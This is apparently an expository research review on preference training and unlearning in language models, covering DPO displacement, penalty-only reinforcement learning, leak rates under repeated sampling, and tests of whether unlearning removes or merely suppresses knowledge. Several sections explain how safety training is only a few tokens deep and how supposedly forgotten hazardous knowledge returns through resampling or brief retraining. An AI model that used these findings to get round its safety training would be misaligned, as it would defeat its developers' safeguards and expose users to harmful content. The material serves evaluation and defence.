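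The paper tests this method, Bounded-DPO, on a small Qwen model trained for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. Under DPO, the preferred and rejected outputs both became less likely, so other responses must have become more likely. Under Bounded-DPO, the preferred outputs became more likely. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Bounded-DPO scored 74.3 on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, compared with 72.7 for DPO and 73.5 for DPO with added training on preferred responses. Each result comes from a single run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

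Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the way DPO keeps a model close to its reference model. DPO derives from an objective that rewards good responses and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is the sum of p_ref × f(t) over all responses, where p_ref is a response's probability under the reference model and *t* is its current probability divided by p_ref. In DPO, f(t) is t ln t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37.

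The DPO loss would provably be the same if the penalty covered only the responses in the dataset. But that narrower objective has undesirable solutions. If some response outside the dataset would earn at least as high a reward as any response in it, the best solution keeps every response in the dataset at or below 37% of its reference probability. The model's loss on each of these responses, preferred or rejected, is then at least 1 nat higher than the reference model's.

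Pipano and colleagues conclude that f should have its lowest point at 1 or above. They choose f(t) = (ln t)²/2 and call the resulting method SquaredPO. It replaces ln t in the DPO loss with (ln t)/t, which gives larger falls in probability extra weight. For the rejected output, a rise in loss of about 1.05 nats under SquaredPO has the same effect as a 3-nat rise under DPO.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those of the original model. DPO's win rate was 51.8% after one epoch, but it fell to 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. SquaredPO's stayed at about 51% throughout, so it prevented the decline from overtraining but hardly improved on the original model. Preferred outputs still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO. The condition on f is necessary for preventing displacement, but the researchers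 have not proved that it is sufficient.

Jian and colleagues compare the gradients of the preferred and rejected outputs' log-probabilities. A DPO update moves the weights in the direction that makes the preferred output more likely and away from the direction that makes the rejected one more likely. If the preferred output's gradient is longer than the rejected one's, a small update must raise the preferred output's probability, whatever the angle between the two gradients. Their "bilevel" method adds a penalty whenever the rejected output's gradient is longer, and treats fine-tuning and preference training as one nested problem instead of two separate stages. They report better results than DPO on reasoning and summarisation benchmarks.

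These changes to the objective weaken or complicate the link between good training and a high loss on rejected outputs. Bounded-DPO and SquaredPO reduce the incentive to raise that loss. In the bilevel method, the condition that guarantees that the preferred output becomes more likely no longer guarantees that the rejected one becomes less likely.

### When penalties alone improve the answers

The evidence so far suggests that penalties tend to move probability to the wrong outputs. But *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can improve a lot from penalties alone.

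They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program checked them. One version of the training used only the correct answers and made them more likely, while another used only the wrong answers and made them less likely. The researchers then tested each model on new problems of the same kind, with up to 256 attempts per problem.

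| Training | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Both, with PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of their weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

The model trained only on penalties was never given a correct answer as an example, yet it became 12.5 points more accurate. Most of the probability taken from wrong answers must have gone to correct ones. Training only on rewards, unlike training only on penalties, made the model's answers less varied, so it failed on some problems that the original model could solve in 256 attempts.

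#### Why the probability goes to better answers here

The example of the Australian capital helps to reconcile these results with the squeezing effect. The developer in that example penalised only "Sydney", so "Melbourne" could replace it. Suppose instead that the model draws an answer, a program checks it, and training takes a gradient-ascent step only if the answer is wrong. The model is then penalised for "Sydney" on 60% of draws and for "Melbourne" on 30%. On average, the logits change by −0.06 for "Sydney", −0.03 for "Melbourne" and +0.09 for "Canberra".

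One average step changes the probabilities of "Sydney", "Melbourne" and "Canberra" to 0.585, 0.302 and 0.113. "Canberra" gains about nine tenths of the probability that "Sydney" loses, compared with one eighth when the developer penalised "Sydney" alone. If "Melbourne" becomes more likely, the model draws it more often, so the developer penalises it more often.

In the ideal case, penalising every wrong answer in proportion to its probability is the same as rewarding every correct one, because the total probabilities of wrong and correct answers sum to one. The differences in the table presumably arise because real training works with a few samples per problem and with individual tokens.

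This result depends on several conditions.

The penalties have to be applied to fresh samples from the model, so that they follow its mistakes as they change and stop once a mistake has become rare. In the objective that Zhu and colleagues analyse, the push on a sampled token is proportional to p(1 − p), so a token with a probability of 0.001 receives almost none. Under gradient ascent on a stored text, the same token would receive nearly the full push, and squeezing would be at its worst. Sampling from the model only once, before training begins, is not enough. Both responses in every pair in the refusal experiment were produced this way.

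When answers can be checked, a program that compares them with the correct answer can mark "Melbourne" as wrong, even if no annotator has ever seen that response. Preference data contains only comparisons, so one response in every pair must be labelled worse. When both responses were refusals, DPO penalised one of them, even though the researchers wanted refusals. A checker that labelled each response separately would have penalised neither.

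**The right answer gains more when the model already gives it some probability.** If "Canberra" had started at 0.001 instead of 0.1, its average gain per step would have been about ninety times smaller on the logit scale. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve almost every test problem within 256 attempts. Qwen3-4B has a mode in which it reasons at length before answering. Training with penalties alone raised its accuracy without that mode to 94.0%, almost the same as the 94.5% it achieved with the mode before training. Zhu and colleagues describe training with penalties alone as refining existing knowledge instead of adding new behaviour.

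These experiments all use mathematics and Qwen models, and every version of the training uses fresh samples. They do not show how much each of these conditions contributes.

#### Which wrong answers are worth penalising?

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained models on multiple-choice questions and found that plausible wrong answers influenced the models more than obviously wrong ones. Training on correct answers alone barely reduced the likelihood of the plausible wrong answers, whereas training on wrong answers as negative examples helped the models identify them.

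*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write convincing solutions with wrong conclusions. Using these solutions as negative examples improved results for three models on seven benchmarks. Simpler ways of choosing negative examples often gave worse results than ordinary reinforcement learning.

The squeezing effect would predict part of this, because an obviously wrong answer is usually improbable already, so penalizing it mostly strengthens the model's current top choice. But the finding is harder to reconcile with the work on displacement, where pairs of similar responses did the most damage, since a convincing wrong solution resembles a correct one. Perhaps the outcome depends on whether the two responses differ in the feature the developer cares about, as a sound proof and a subtly flawed one do, or only in wording, as two refusals do. An experiment could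 test this by measuring the CHES scores of pairs of correct and convincing wrong solutions, then tracking the probability of correct solutions outside the training data.

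## Does a higher loss mean the model stops the unwanted behaviour?

In an early experiment on unlearning, a model kept giving harmful answers after its loss on them had risen above 60. Yao and colleagues had applied gradient ascent to OPT-1.3B, a small general-purpose language model, using harmful question-and-answer pairs from a public safety dataset. The loss passed that level after about 200 batches, when the model still answered a request for insults about smelly hair with a slur. It stopped giving harmful answers only after about 1,000 batches, when it replied to the same prompts with only whitespace.

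A response with a total loss of 60 nats has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶, so the model would almost never have reproduced the answers it was trained to avoid, but it wrote other harmful answers. Yao and colleagues give responses to three prompts, which are enough to show that the model could still write harmful answers but too few to show how often it did.

Gradient ascent has no built-in limit, and by the time the harmful answers stopped, it had also damaged the model's other behaviour. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, the model wrote "Answer:" over and over.

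Yao and colleagues drew several practical lessons from this.

- Training should continue for three to five times as many batches after the loss jumps.
- Adding random, unrelated answers to the harmful prompts as training targets helps the model to forget the harmful ones.
- A penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary prompts protects its other abilities better than simply training on ordinary text.
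- The ordinary prompts should have the same format as the harmful ones. If the harmful examples are questions and the ordinary text comes from books, the model can learn to write nonsense after any question.

With these changes, the share of harmful responses to new harmful prompts fell from 53% to 7% for OPT-1.3B and from 51.5% to 3% for Llama 2 7B. Most of the new responses were still whitespace or nonsense. These models are old, but the results still matter for the loss test, because a developer who stopped training when the loss jumped would have had a model that still gave harmful answers.

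### One behaviour, a thousand wordings

The loss measures the probability of one text, whereas a behaviour usually covers a great many texts. Its probability is the sum of theirs.

Suppose a model can give the same bad answer in 1,000 wordings, each with a probability of 0.0005, so it gives the bad answer half the time and refuses the other half. A researcher has ten of the wordings.

| | Loss on each of the ten wordings, in nats | Probability of the bad answer |
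|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| Training makes only those ten wordings almost impossible | 60 | 0.497 |
| Training makes all 1,000 wordings ten times less probable | 9.9 | 0.05 |

In the second row, the loss rises by more than 52 nats, but the behaviour hardly changes. (The figure of 0.497 assumes that the lost probability spreads over all the other responses in proportion to their original probabilities.) In the third row, the loss rises by only 2.3 nats, but the model gives the bad answer a tenth as often.

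The third row is a realistic result of training a model to refuse. If the probability of a refusal rises from 0.5 to 0.95, every bad answer becomes ten times less probable, and most of that drop occurs where the answer first differs from a refusal. The drop adds 2.3 nats to the answer's total loss, which barely changes the per-token loss if the answer is long.

If the loss on an output rises by Δ nats, its probability is multiplied by e^(−Δ). The share of the behaviour that remains after training is therefore exactly the average of e^(−Δ) over bad outputs sampled from the reference model.

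The average rise in loss overstates the improvement whenever the rise varies between outputs. Suppose the loss rises by 10 nats on half of the bad outputs and doesn't change on the other half. Half of the behaviour remains, but the average rise of 5 nats would imply that only e^(−5), or 0.7%, does.

The relation holds only for bad outputs sampled from the reference model, so answers written by people or other models are not a valid substitute. Such a sample can still miss outputs that the reference model rarely produced but the trained model now produces often.

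### Counting bad outputs

Researchers can avoid the problem of wording by having the model generate responses and counting the unwanted ones, but this gives only an estimate. Yao and colleagues tested OPT-1.3B, trained without the random answers, on 200 prompts from training and 200 new ones. They report harmful rates of 1% (two responses) on the training prompts and 3% (six responses) on the new ones. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.1 to 3.6% and 1.1 to 6.4%, so the difference might easily be due to chance.

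Many evaluations use only one response per prompt, generated by greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token. This can hide frequent failures. If a model begins a refusal with probability 0.55 and a harmful answer with probability 0.45, greedy decoding will always produce the refusal, but sampling will produce the harmful answer nearly half the time.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) proposes evaluating the whole distribution of outputs instead. The method is to sample many responses to a prompt, score each one for how much unwanted information it contains, and compute an upper bound on the probability that the next response will leak such information.

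When each response is scored as either leaking or not, the standard Clopper–Pearson bound gives an upper limit on the probability of a leak. If *S* of *n* responses leak, the bound at confidence 1 − α is the (1 − α) quantile of a beta distribution with parameters *S* + 1 and *n* − *S*. If none leak, it simplifies to 1 − α^(1/*n*).

| Samples, none of them bad | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
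| 20 | 13.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

A clean set of 200 responses is therefore compatible with a bad response in every 70 or so.

Scores between 0 and 1 need a different bound, which holds at every threshold at once but is looser. Even if none of 1,024 responses scored above a chosen threshold, the upper bound on the probability of a response scoring above it would be 3.8% at 95% confidence. Scholten and colleagues also bound the score's mean and standard deviation, since two models with the same average score can differ in how often they leak a lot.

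Researchers tested a version of Llama 2 that others had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. With greedy decoding, it appeared to have forgotten them. With sampling, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The true rates may be lower than these bounds, but the sampled responses did contain correct answers. Three other models, tested on 100 harmful requests, also produced more toxic text with sampling than greedy decoding had suggested.

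#### When users can try again

A user who doesn't get the unwanted answer can ask again. If the model gives that answer in 1% of its responses, the chance of getting it at least once in 128 attempts is 72%.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Leak@k* using the expected score of the most revealing of *k* responses. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to forget some of the invented authors in TOFU, then sampled 200 responses to each question about those authors. They used a separate model to judge whether each response implied the correct answer.

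| Model | One response | Most revealing of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, a later variant | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE, the researchers' method | 0.001 | 0.041 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.169 | 0.622 |

The last row weakens Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. The retrained model never saw the authors, but for most questions at least one of its 128 responses implied the correct answer, presumably because it made many different guesses. In another test, they asked a model that had never seen a particular news article which number would replace bus route 666 in it. The model gave the correct number, 669, at least once in 64 attempts. At 128 attempts, NPO's score of 0.745 is about 0.12 higher than the retrained model's, and that difference is a better estimate of what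 NPO failed to make the model forget than the full score.

Leak rates also differ widely between questions. If NPO's leak rate were 0.206 on every question, a leak in 128 attempts would be practically certain. The actual figure is 0.745, so the model almost never gave the correct answer to about a quarter of the questions and must have leaked the others at a higher rate than the average.

These leaks often start with one unlikely token, after which the model assigns the rest of the unwanted answer a high probability. In the three-token example at the start, for instance, training changed only the first token. Sampling settings that exclude unlikely tokens can therefore stop the leak without changing the model. One such setting, top-p, limits sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds *p*. On TOFU, leakage stayed almost constant over repeated attempts when *p* was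 0.2 and grew steeply when *p* was 1.

Scholten and colleagues proposed a training method that makes answers to the forgotten questions less varied. In their tests, it reduced the chance of a leak. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added it to NPO, the scores were 0.246 for one response and 0.764 for the most revealing of 128, slightly worse than with NPO alone. The two groups used different models, which may explain part of the disagreement.

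RULE addresses the problem of many wordings. After each round of unlearning, it samples several answers from the current model, adds the leaking answers to the set of texts to forget, and trains again. This reduced leakage far below the retrained model's. That would suit a developer who only wants the answers never to appear, but the resulting model doesn't behave as if it had never been trained on text about the authors.

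### Bad outputs too rare to sample

Sampling works badly when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million responses, a researcher would need about three million responses without a failure. If the judge wrongly flags one good response in 1,000, false alarms would also outnumber real failures by about a thousand to one at that failure rate.

Training has a similar difficulty, because reinforcement learning penalises an output directly only when the model samples it. Its effect on bad outputs therefore weakens as they become rarer. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) argue that this isn't good enough for systems that answer billions of queries. At one failure in a million, a billion queries would produce about 1,000 bad outputs.

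They demonstrated the effect with DistilGPT2, which continued the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A continuation counted as bad if it contained a token from a list of mostly swear words. This setting was small enough for the researchers to add up the probabilities of all the bad continuations instead of estimating the total from samples. Under two standard reinforcement learning methods, this total fell quickly at first and then almost levelled off.

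Their own method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find bad outputs that the first is still fairly likely to write. The second model aims to write each output *y* with a probability proportional to

p(y | x) × e^(−β × reward),

where β sets how strongly the search favours low rewards. Suppose a model writes a good answer with a reward of 5 in 99.9% of cases and a bad one with a reward of −5 in the rest. With β = 1, the bad answer would make up about 96% of the second model's outputs. RePULSe applies gradient ascent to the outputs it finds, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on the first model's own samples.

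In the small setting, the total probability of bad continuations kept falling and ended much lower than with the standard methods, at almost the same average reward. Zhao and colleagues then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, counting an output as bad if it got a very low score from a reward model. On new prompts, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of bad outputs. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with optimised prompts, although that test used only ten prompts.

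RePULSe's advantage depends on how long training can run. It needs samples from both models, so with a fixed number of samples it makes half as many updates to the main model. Standard methods, which made more updates, did better when training was still far from finished. The second model may also have little to learn from if the main model is already well trained and almost never fails, which is when searching for failures would be most useful.

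The same idea could improve the loss test. Searching for bad outputs that the current model is still likely to write should give more relevant texts than an old file of rejected outputs.

### Which rejected outputs are worth unlearning?

Developers who train on preference data usually want people to prefer the model's answers overall, which is a broader goal than stopping the model from giving a bad answer. A higher loss on a particular rejected output may not help with that broader goal.

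Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, estimated how much unlearning a given example would change a model's preference score *J*, the average reward of its outputs. For small changes, their estimate is

change in J ≈ −(ω/2) × ⟨gradient of J, gradient of ln p(example)⟩,

where ω is the weight on the example and the angle brackets denote the inner product. If the changes to the weights that make an example more likely would also improve the model's score, unlearning the example makes the score worse.

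This can easily happen with a rejected output, since much of it may be worth keeping.

The effect of a single example was too small to display, so the researchers formed 150 random groups of 32 rejected examples and compared the change in score after unlearning each group. They did this for Llama 2 on three datasets, covering harmfulness, helpfulness and false claims. Unlearning some groups improved the score, and unlearning others made it worse. The researchers estimated that a few individual examples had a large benefit and most had almost none.

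The U2A method selects the examples with the highest estimated benefit and gives them different weights. On the harmfulness dataset, Llama 3's average reward was −19.8 before training. Gradient ascent on all the rejected examples raised it to −18.0, and gradient ascent with U2A raised it to −7.6. Adding examples beyond a certain number did not improve the results further and sometimes made them slightly worse.

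Since U2A chooses examples for their predicted effect on reward, a rise in reward is partly to be expected. Win rates against another model are a stricter check. On UltraFeedback, adjusted for length, they were:

| Model | Before training | DPO | Gradient ascent with U2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.9% | 16.6% | 20.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 25.3% | 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.0% | 14.5% | 15.0% |

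Unlearning a well-chosen set of rejected outputs did about as well as DPO, which also trains on preferred outputs. Unlearning had no clear advantage over DPO for Llama 2 on the harmfulness data. Feng and colleagues say this is partly because the model gets no examples of what it should write instead.

The loss test averages the rise in loss over a whole set of rejected outputs, so it gives equal weight to texts with very different effects on the model. A developer could double the average rise by penalising hundreds of examples, yet leave the answers people see unchanged or make them worse.

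### The same fact under a different question

Paraphrases of a bad answer are one way for a behaviour to survive. A different question can also bring the same information back. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tested this with 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, the loss of a space shuttle in 1986. They asked about each fact in three ways:

- A direct question names the disaster and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart.
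- A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the subject, such as which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.
- An indirect question omits the name and asks about "the disaster of January 1986", so the model has to work out the subject first.

Each question had 15 variants, and a fact counted as forgotten only if the model didn't reveal it in response to any of them. The first four columns below show the share of facts that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still revealed after unlearning with an earlier dataset, whose own evaluation only paraphrases its training questions. The last column shows the share after unlearning with the researchers' dataset, SUITE, which includes reverse questions.

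| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any form | Any form, trained on SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary training | 0% | 12% | 8% | 16% | 4% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 96% | 12% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

RMU disturbs the model's internal representations of the unwanted text instead of penalising the text's probability. It was nearly perfect when judged by direct questions but achieved nothing by the strictest measure.

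NPO's result is more encouraging. Most of its failures came from reverse questions, and it did much better once the training data included them. The model trained with NPO also revealed few facts when asked indirect questions, which SUITE leaves out of training. The range of training questions therefore mattered at least as much as the method. However, these figures come from one topic and one small model, and each fact accounts for 4 percentage points.

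A researcher who measured the loss only on answers to direct questions would probably have missed the problem. The model can still give "Challenger" a high probability as the answer to a reverse question, even when "73 seconds" has become very improbable as the answer to the direct question.

Some methods also made the model forget things it should have kept. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 44% of questions about the shuttle that were unrelated to the disaster. After training on the earlier dataset, it answered no more than 16% correctly with any method. When asked for the first repeated letter in "Challenger", the original model correctly answered "L". The NPO-trained model answered "C", and the RMU-trained model repeated the word "Answer".

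### Benchmarks can reward the wrong change

Researchers often summarise all this in one forgetting score. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, checked what such a score shows about a model's answers. They used GRPO with four rewards to train Qwen2.5 models to forget targets from RWKU, a benchmark about real-world knowledge. They wanted the models to answer questions near the target usefully without revealing anything specific.

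A separate model then judged answers to held-out questions. The table gives the 3-billion-parameter model's medians over ten targets for three of the rewards. Before GRPO, the researchers had briefly fine-tuned this model on examples of the general answers they wanted.

| What the reward favours | Change in RWKU forget score (lower is better) | Answers that leak | Answers useful on the general topic | Answers that refuse or avoid the question |
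|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding listed words | −0.316 | 33% | 60% | 73% |
| Avoiding listed words without refusing | −0.217 | 45% | 95% | 33% |
| Refusing | −0.261 | 0% | 7% | 100% |

The model trained with the first reward improved most on the benchmark, yet a third of its answers still leaked. The model trained to refuse leaked nothing but scored worse. The three models' benchmark scores differ little compared with the variation between targets, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish them, although they behave very differently.

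The fourth reward came from a judge model that favoured general answers without specific details. Only 2% of the resulting answers leaked, and 98% were useful on the general topic. But the researchers' labels for held-out answers also come from a model, and one answer can receive more than one label. The judge labelled 83% of these answers as refusing or avoiding the question, perhaps because a general answer avoids the specific point.

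Reisizadeh and colleagues found a simpler example on WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. A model trained with NPO scored 26%, about what guessing among four options would give. When the researchers added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. When they asked the model to answer in its own words, it wrote gibberish. The low score therefore reflected damage to the model as much as loss of the hazardous knowledge.

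### When the loss and sampled behaviour agree

When the unwanted answer is a single token, the loss determines how often the model gives that answer when sampled at a temperature of 1. If the loss on an unwanted "Yes" rises from 0.1 to 3 nats, its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.05, so a researcher will see it in about one sample in twenty.

The same is nearly true of a password or other exact string. The loss is the better measure for such strings, especially if the model produces them too rarely to show up in samples. But the model could introduce the password in many ways, so the researcher has to measure the loss on it after other likely introductions as well as the recorded one.

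For open-ended behaviour, the two measures should agree if the scored texts are the reference model's own bad outputs, the loss rises by a similar amount on all of them, and the prompts and sampling settings match those in use. A researcher can check this with the relation between loss and behaviour given earlier. If the reference model misbehaves in 20% of its responses, and e^(−Δ) averages 0.25 over a sample of those responses, the predicted rate after training is 20% × 0.25 = 5%. If the trained model instead misbehaves in 15% of new samples, most of the remaining bad outputs are probably of kinds that the reference model seldom wrote.

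This check works best for short outputs. With long ones, the loss may rise by tens of nats on some texts and fall on others. A single text whose loss falls by 10 nats counts as much as 22,000 texts whose loss doesn't change, so the average can depend almost entirely on one or two examples.

A higher loss on the rejected outputs came with less of the unwanted behaviour in Pi and colleagues' study of image descriptions, but not in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments. The rejected outputs in the image study contained the fault that the researchers wanted to reduce, whereas most of those in the refusal experiments were themselves refusals, which Razin and colleagues wanted the model to keep producing.

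If the loss and the sampled rate of unwanted outputs disagree, the sampled rate is better evidence of what users will see, provided there are many samples and the prompts are realistic. A clear fall in the rate matters even if the loss barely changes, because a shift towards refusal may add only 2 or 3 nats to the loss on a long answer. Bad samples also matter when the loss is high. However, a low sampled rate doesn't show whether a little further training would bring the behaviour back.

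## Does a higher loss show that the pattern has been removed?

We would expect a high loss on an unwanted output after either removal or suppression. Suppose someone asks two models for the founding year of the World Health Organization. Both assign the correct answer, 1948, a probability of 0.01, which is a loss of 4.6 nats. One model never learned the date and spreads its probability over about a hundred plausible years. The other learned it, but later training made it decline to answer 99% of the time, and it gives the right year the remaining 1%. Anything that weakens the second model's tendency to decline will make it give the right year more often, but the first model has no knowledge of the date to recover.

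The loss depends only on a model's predictions after the prompts tested, and many different sets of weights produce the same predictions there. Even a larger rise in loss doesn't show that the pattern has been removed, because a strong tendency to decline can raise the loss as much as ignorance can, or more. To tell a model that has lost the pattern from one that declines to produce it, researchers have to change the context, look at more than the total loss, train the models further or examine how they compute their answers.

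### Text that a model has only seen as a bad example

Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, asked whether a model could learn a text from training that only ever penalised that text, and then produce it in another context. He used random passwords of 16 tokens, with each token drawn from a set of 26. A model that has learned this format but not a particular password should give each token in that password a probability of 1/26, which is a loss of 3.26 nats per token, or about 52 nats for the whole password.

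He trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, in three phases:

1. He fine-tuned it on 8,192 random passwords, each after the word "regular", until it guessed as well as a model without any memorised passwords can.
2. He ran DPO, again with "regular" in the prompt. The preferred outputs were random passwords, and the rejected outputs were 2,560 fixed passwords that each appeared 60 times.
3. He trained the model to produce 95% of the rejected passwords after a different word, "reverse". The DPO penalty after "regular" continued at the same time, with five times the weight of this new task. He held out the other 5% of the rejected passwords, so the model never trained on them after "reverse".

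The second phase made the rejected passwords extremely improbable, which would look like thorough unlearning on the loss test. But the model could give these passwords a lower probability than other random ones only if it had memorised them, so the penalty had added information to the model.

In the third phase, the probability of the held-out passwords after "reverse" rose above chance. At the best point in training, each token's probability was on average 13% above the chance level of 1/26, and Roger found this consistently over eight runs. This lowers the loss by only 0.12 nats per token, but over 16 tokens it makes the whole password about seven times as probable as a blind guess. The password is still far too improbable to appear in samples.

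Picking the best point in training could exaggerate the effect, so Roger applied the same measure to random passwords. Their probability stayed slightly below the guessing level. The effect disappeared when he used the same prefix throughout or didn't freeze the second half of the network during the second phase. (One sentence in the paper's results refers to the first half, but the method and a figure caption both refer to the second.) Freezing the later layers forces the model to memorise the passwords in earlier ones, where the rest of the network can use them for something else. The effect also appeared only with a held-out share below 25%, and only in some of the Pythia models, where it was a brief bump in the curves rather than a stable result.

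This result shows that penalising a text can teach a model what the text is, but Roger built the setting to produce that effect. It is therefore little evidence of how often ordinary preference training does the same. However, the third phase resembles feedback-conditioned training, in which a model learns to write bad outputs after unfavourable feedback. The result also fits with Hamdan and Yuret's finding that training on wrong answers as negative examples makes models better at recognising them.

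A researcher can check whether the pattern remains by measuring the loss on rejected outputs in several contexts. If the loss is high in the original context but returns to the reference model's level in another, the pattern is still there. A high loss in every tested context suggests that the pattern has been removed, but this evidence is weaker because there are always contexts that nobody has tried.

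### Where in the response the loss rises

Suppose the loss on a 100-token response rises by 10 nats. If the whole rise comes from the first three tokens, the remaining 97 are as probable as before, given those three. If instead each token contributes 0.1 nats, the last 97 tokens are about 16,000 times less probable, given the same first three. The total loss is the same in both cases, but an evaluator can distinguish them by looking at the loss on each token, which the program already computes to get the total.

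Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes how a model predicts the first few tokens of a harmful answer. They compared Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT with their base models, using harmful answers to 330 requests. At each token, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each pair's predictions. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the safety-trained models predicted the next token much as the base models did.

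Changing how a model's answers begin is enough to make it look safe. The Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with the first words of a refusal, such as "I cannot", the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording. The base model had already learned how refusals continue, so safety training only had to teach it to begin them.

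Qi and colleagues explain this partly by the training data. People rarely write examples in which a response begins to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal almost never produces other openings, so training rarely penalises what follows them.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds an explanation based on gradients. A base model tends to continue a text consistently, so once a refusal has begun, it already predicts the rest well. Because ordinary training barely changes the predictions for tokens that are already probable, the training signal is concentrated on the refusal's early tokens. The paper argues that this applies to both fine-tuning and DPO.

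Developers can make the change extend further into the response. Qi and colleagues increased the divergence at later tokens by training on responses that begin with harmful content and then turn into refusals. *SAVeR²* (2026) presents a method for models that reason before they answer, and reports a divergence that stays high across the whole response on safety data and low on general data. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before it decides how to respond. The divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades.

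A rise in loss only at the opening is good evidence of suppression, since the model still predicts the rest of the unwanted text. A rise at every position is weaker evidence of removal, because a model can learn to refuse later in an answer without losing the content. Qi and colleagues trained a model on bad openings, and it learned to return to a refusal from further into an answer, which did not require it to lose any of the content it no longer wrote.

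### How easily the pattern comes back

If a pattern has been removed, a model has to learn it again from scratch, so one test is to train the model briefly on the unwanted outputs and measure how fast its loss on them falls. But any model's loss on a text falls when it trains on that text. A researcher needs to know how fast the loss would fall in a model that had never learned the pattern to tell whether the training restored the pattern or taught it again.

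Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by retraining on some facts and testing others. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, θ the weights of the original model and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. The definition only works for facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the training data.

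To test whether unlearning has removed facts from a model's weights, a researcher takes a set of independent facts and tries to make the model forget all of them. The researcher then retrains the model on four fifths of the facts and tests it on the remaining fifth. Because the facts are independent, learning some of them cannot teach the model the others. If the model recalls any of the facts it wasn't retrained on, those facts must still have been in the weights.

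Deeb and Roger did this with Llama 3 8B and three methods: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training, RMU, and training on incorrect answers. For facts from the model's original training, such as the years of historical events, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Stronger unlearning made little difference. Accuracy on the events returned even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%.

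The results differed for invented birthdays that the model had learned in a short round of fine-tuning, with recovery below 35% for the two methods other than RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, TOFU, which also tests fine-tuned facts, may overstate how well unlearning works on knowledge the model learned before fine-tuning.

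As a control, a model that had never trained on any of the birthdays before retraining reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones afterward. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so retraining taught the model almost nothing about them.

A fact may remain in a model even if retraining fails to recover it. If the model suppressed each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to create a difficult case of this kind by training a model to hide certain birthdays while still giving others. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. This suggests that retraining can recover facts hidden in this way, but the evidence comes from a single artificial example.

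A more serious limitation for feedback training is that most rejected outputs are not independent facts. If a researcher retrains a model on half of a set of insulting answers, the loss on the other half will fall even if the model had lost the ability to insult people, because the first half teaches that ability again. Deeb and Roger acknowledge the same problem with capabilities such as coding.

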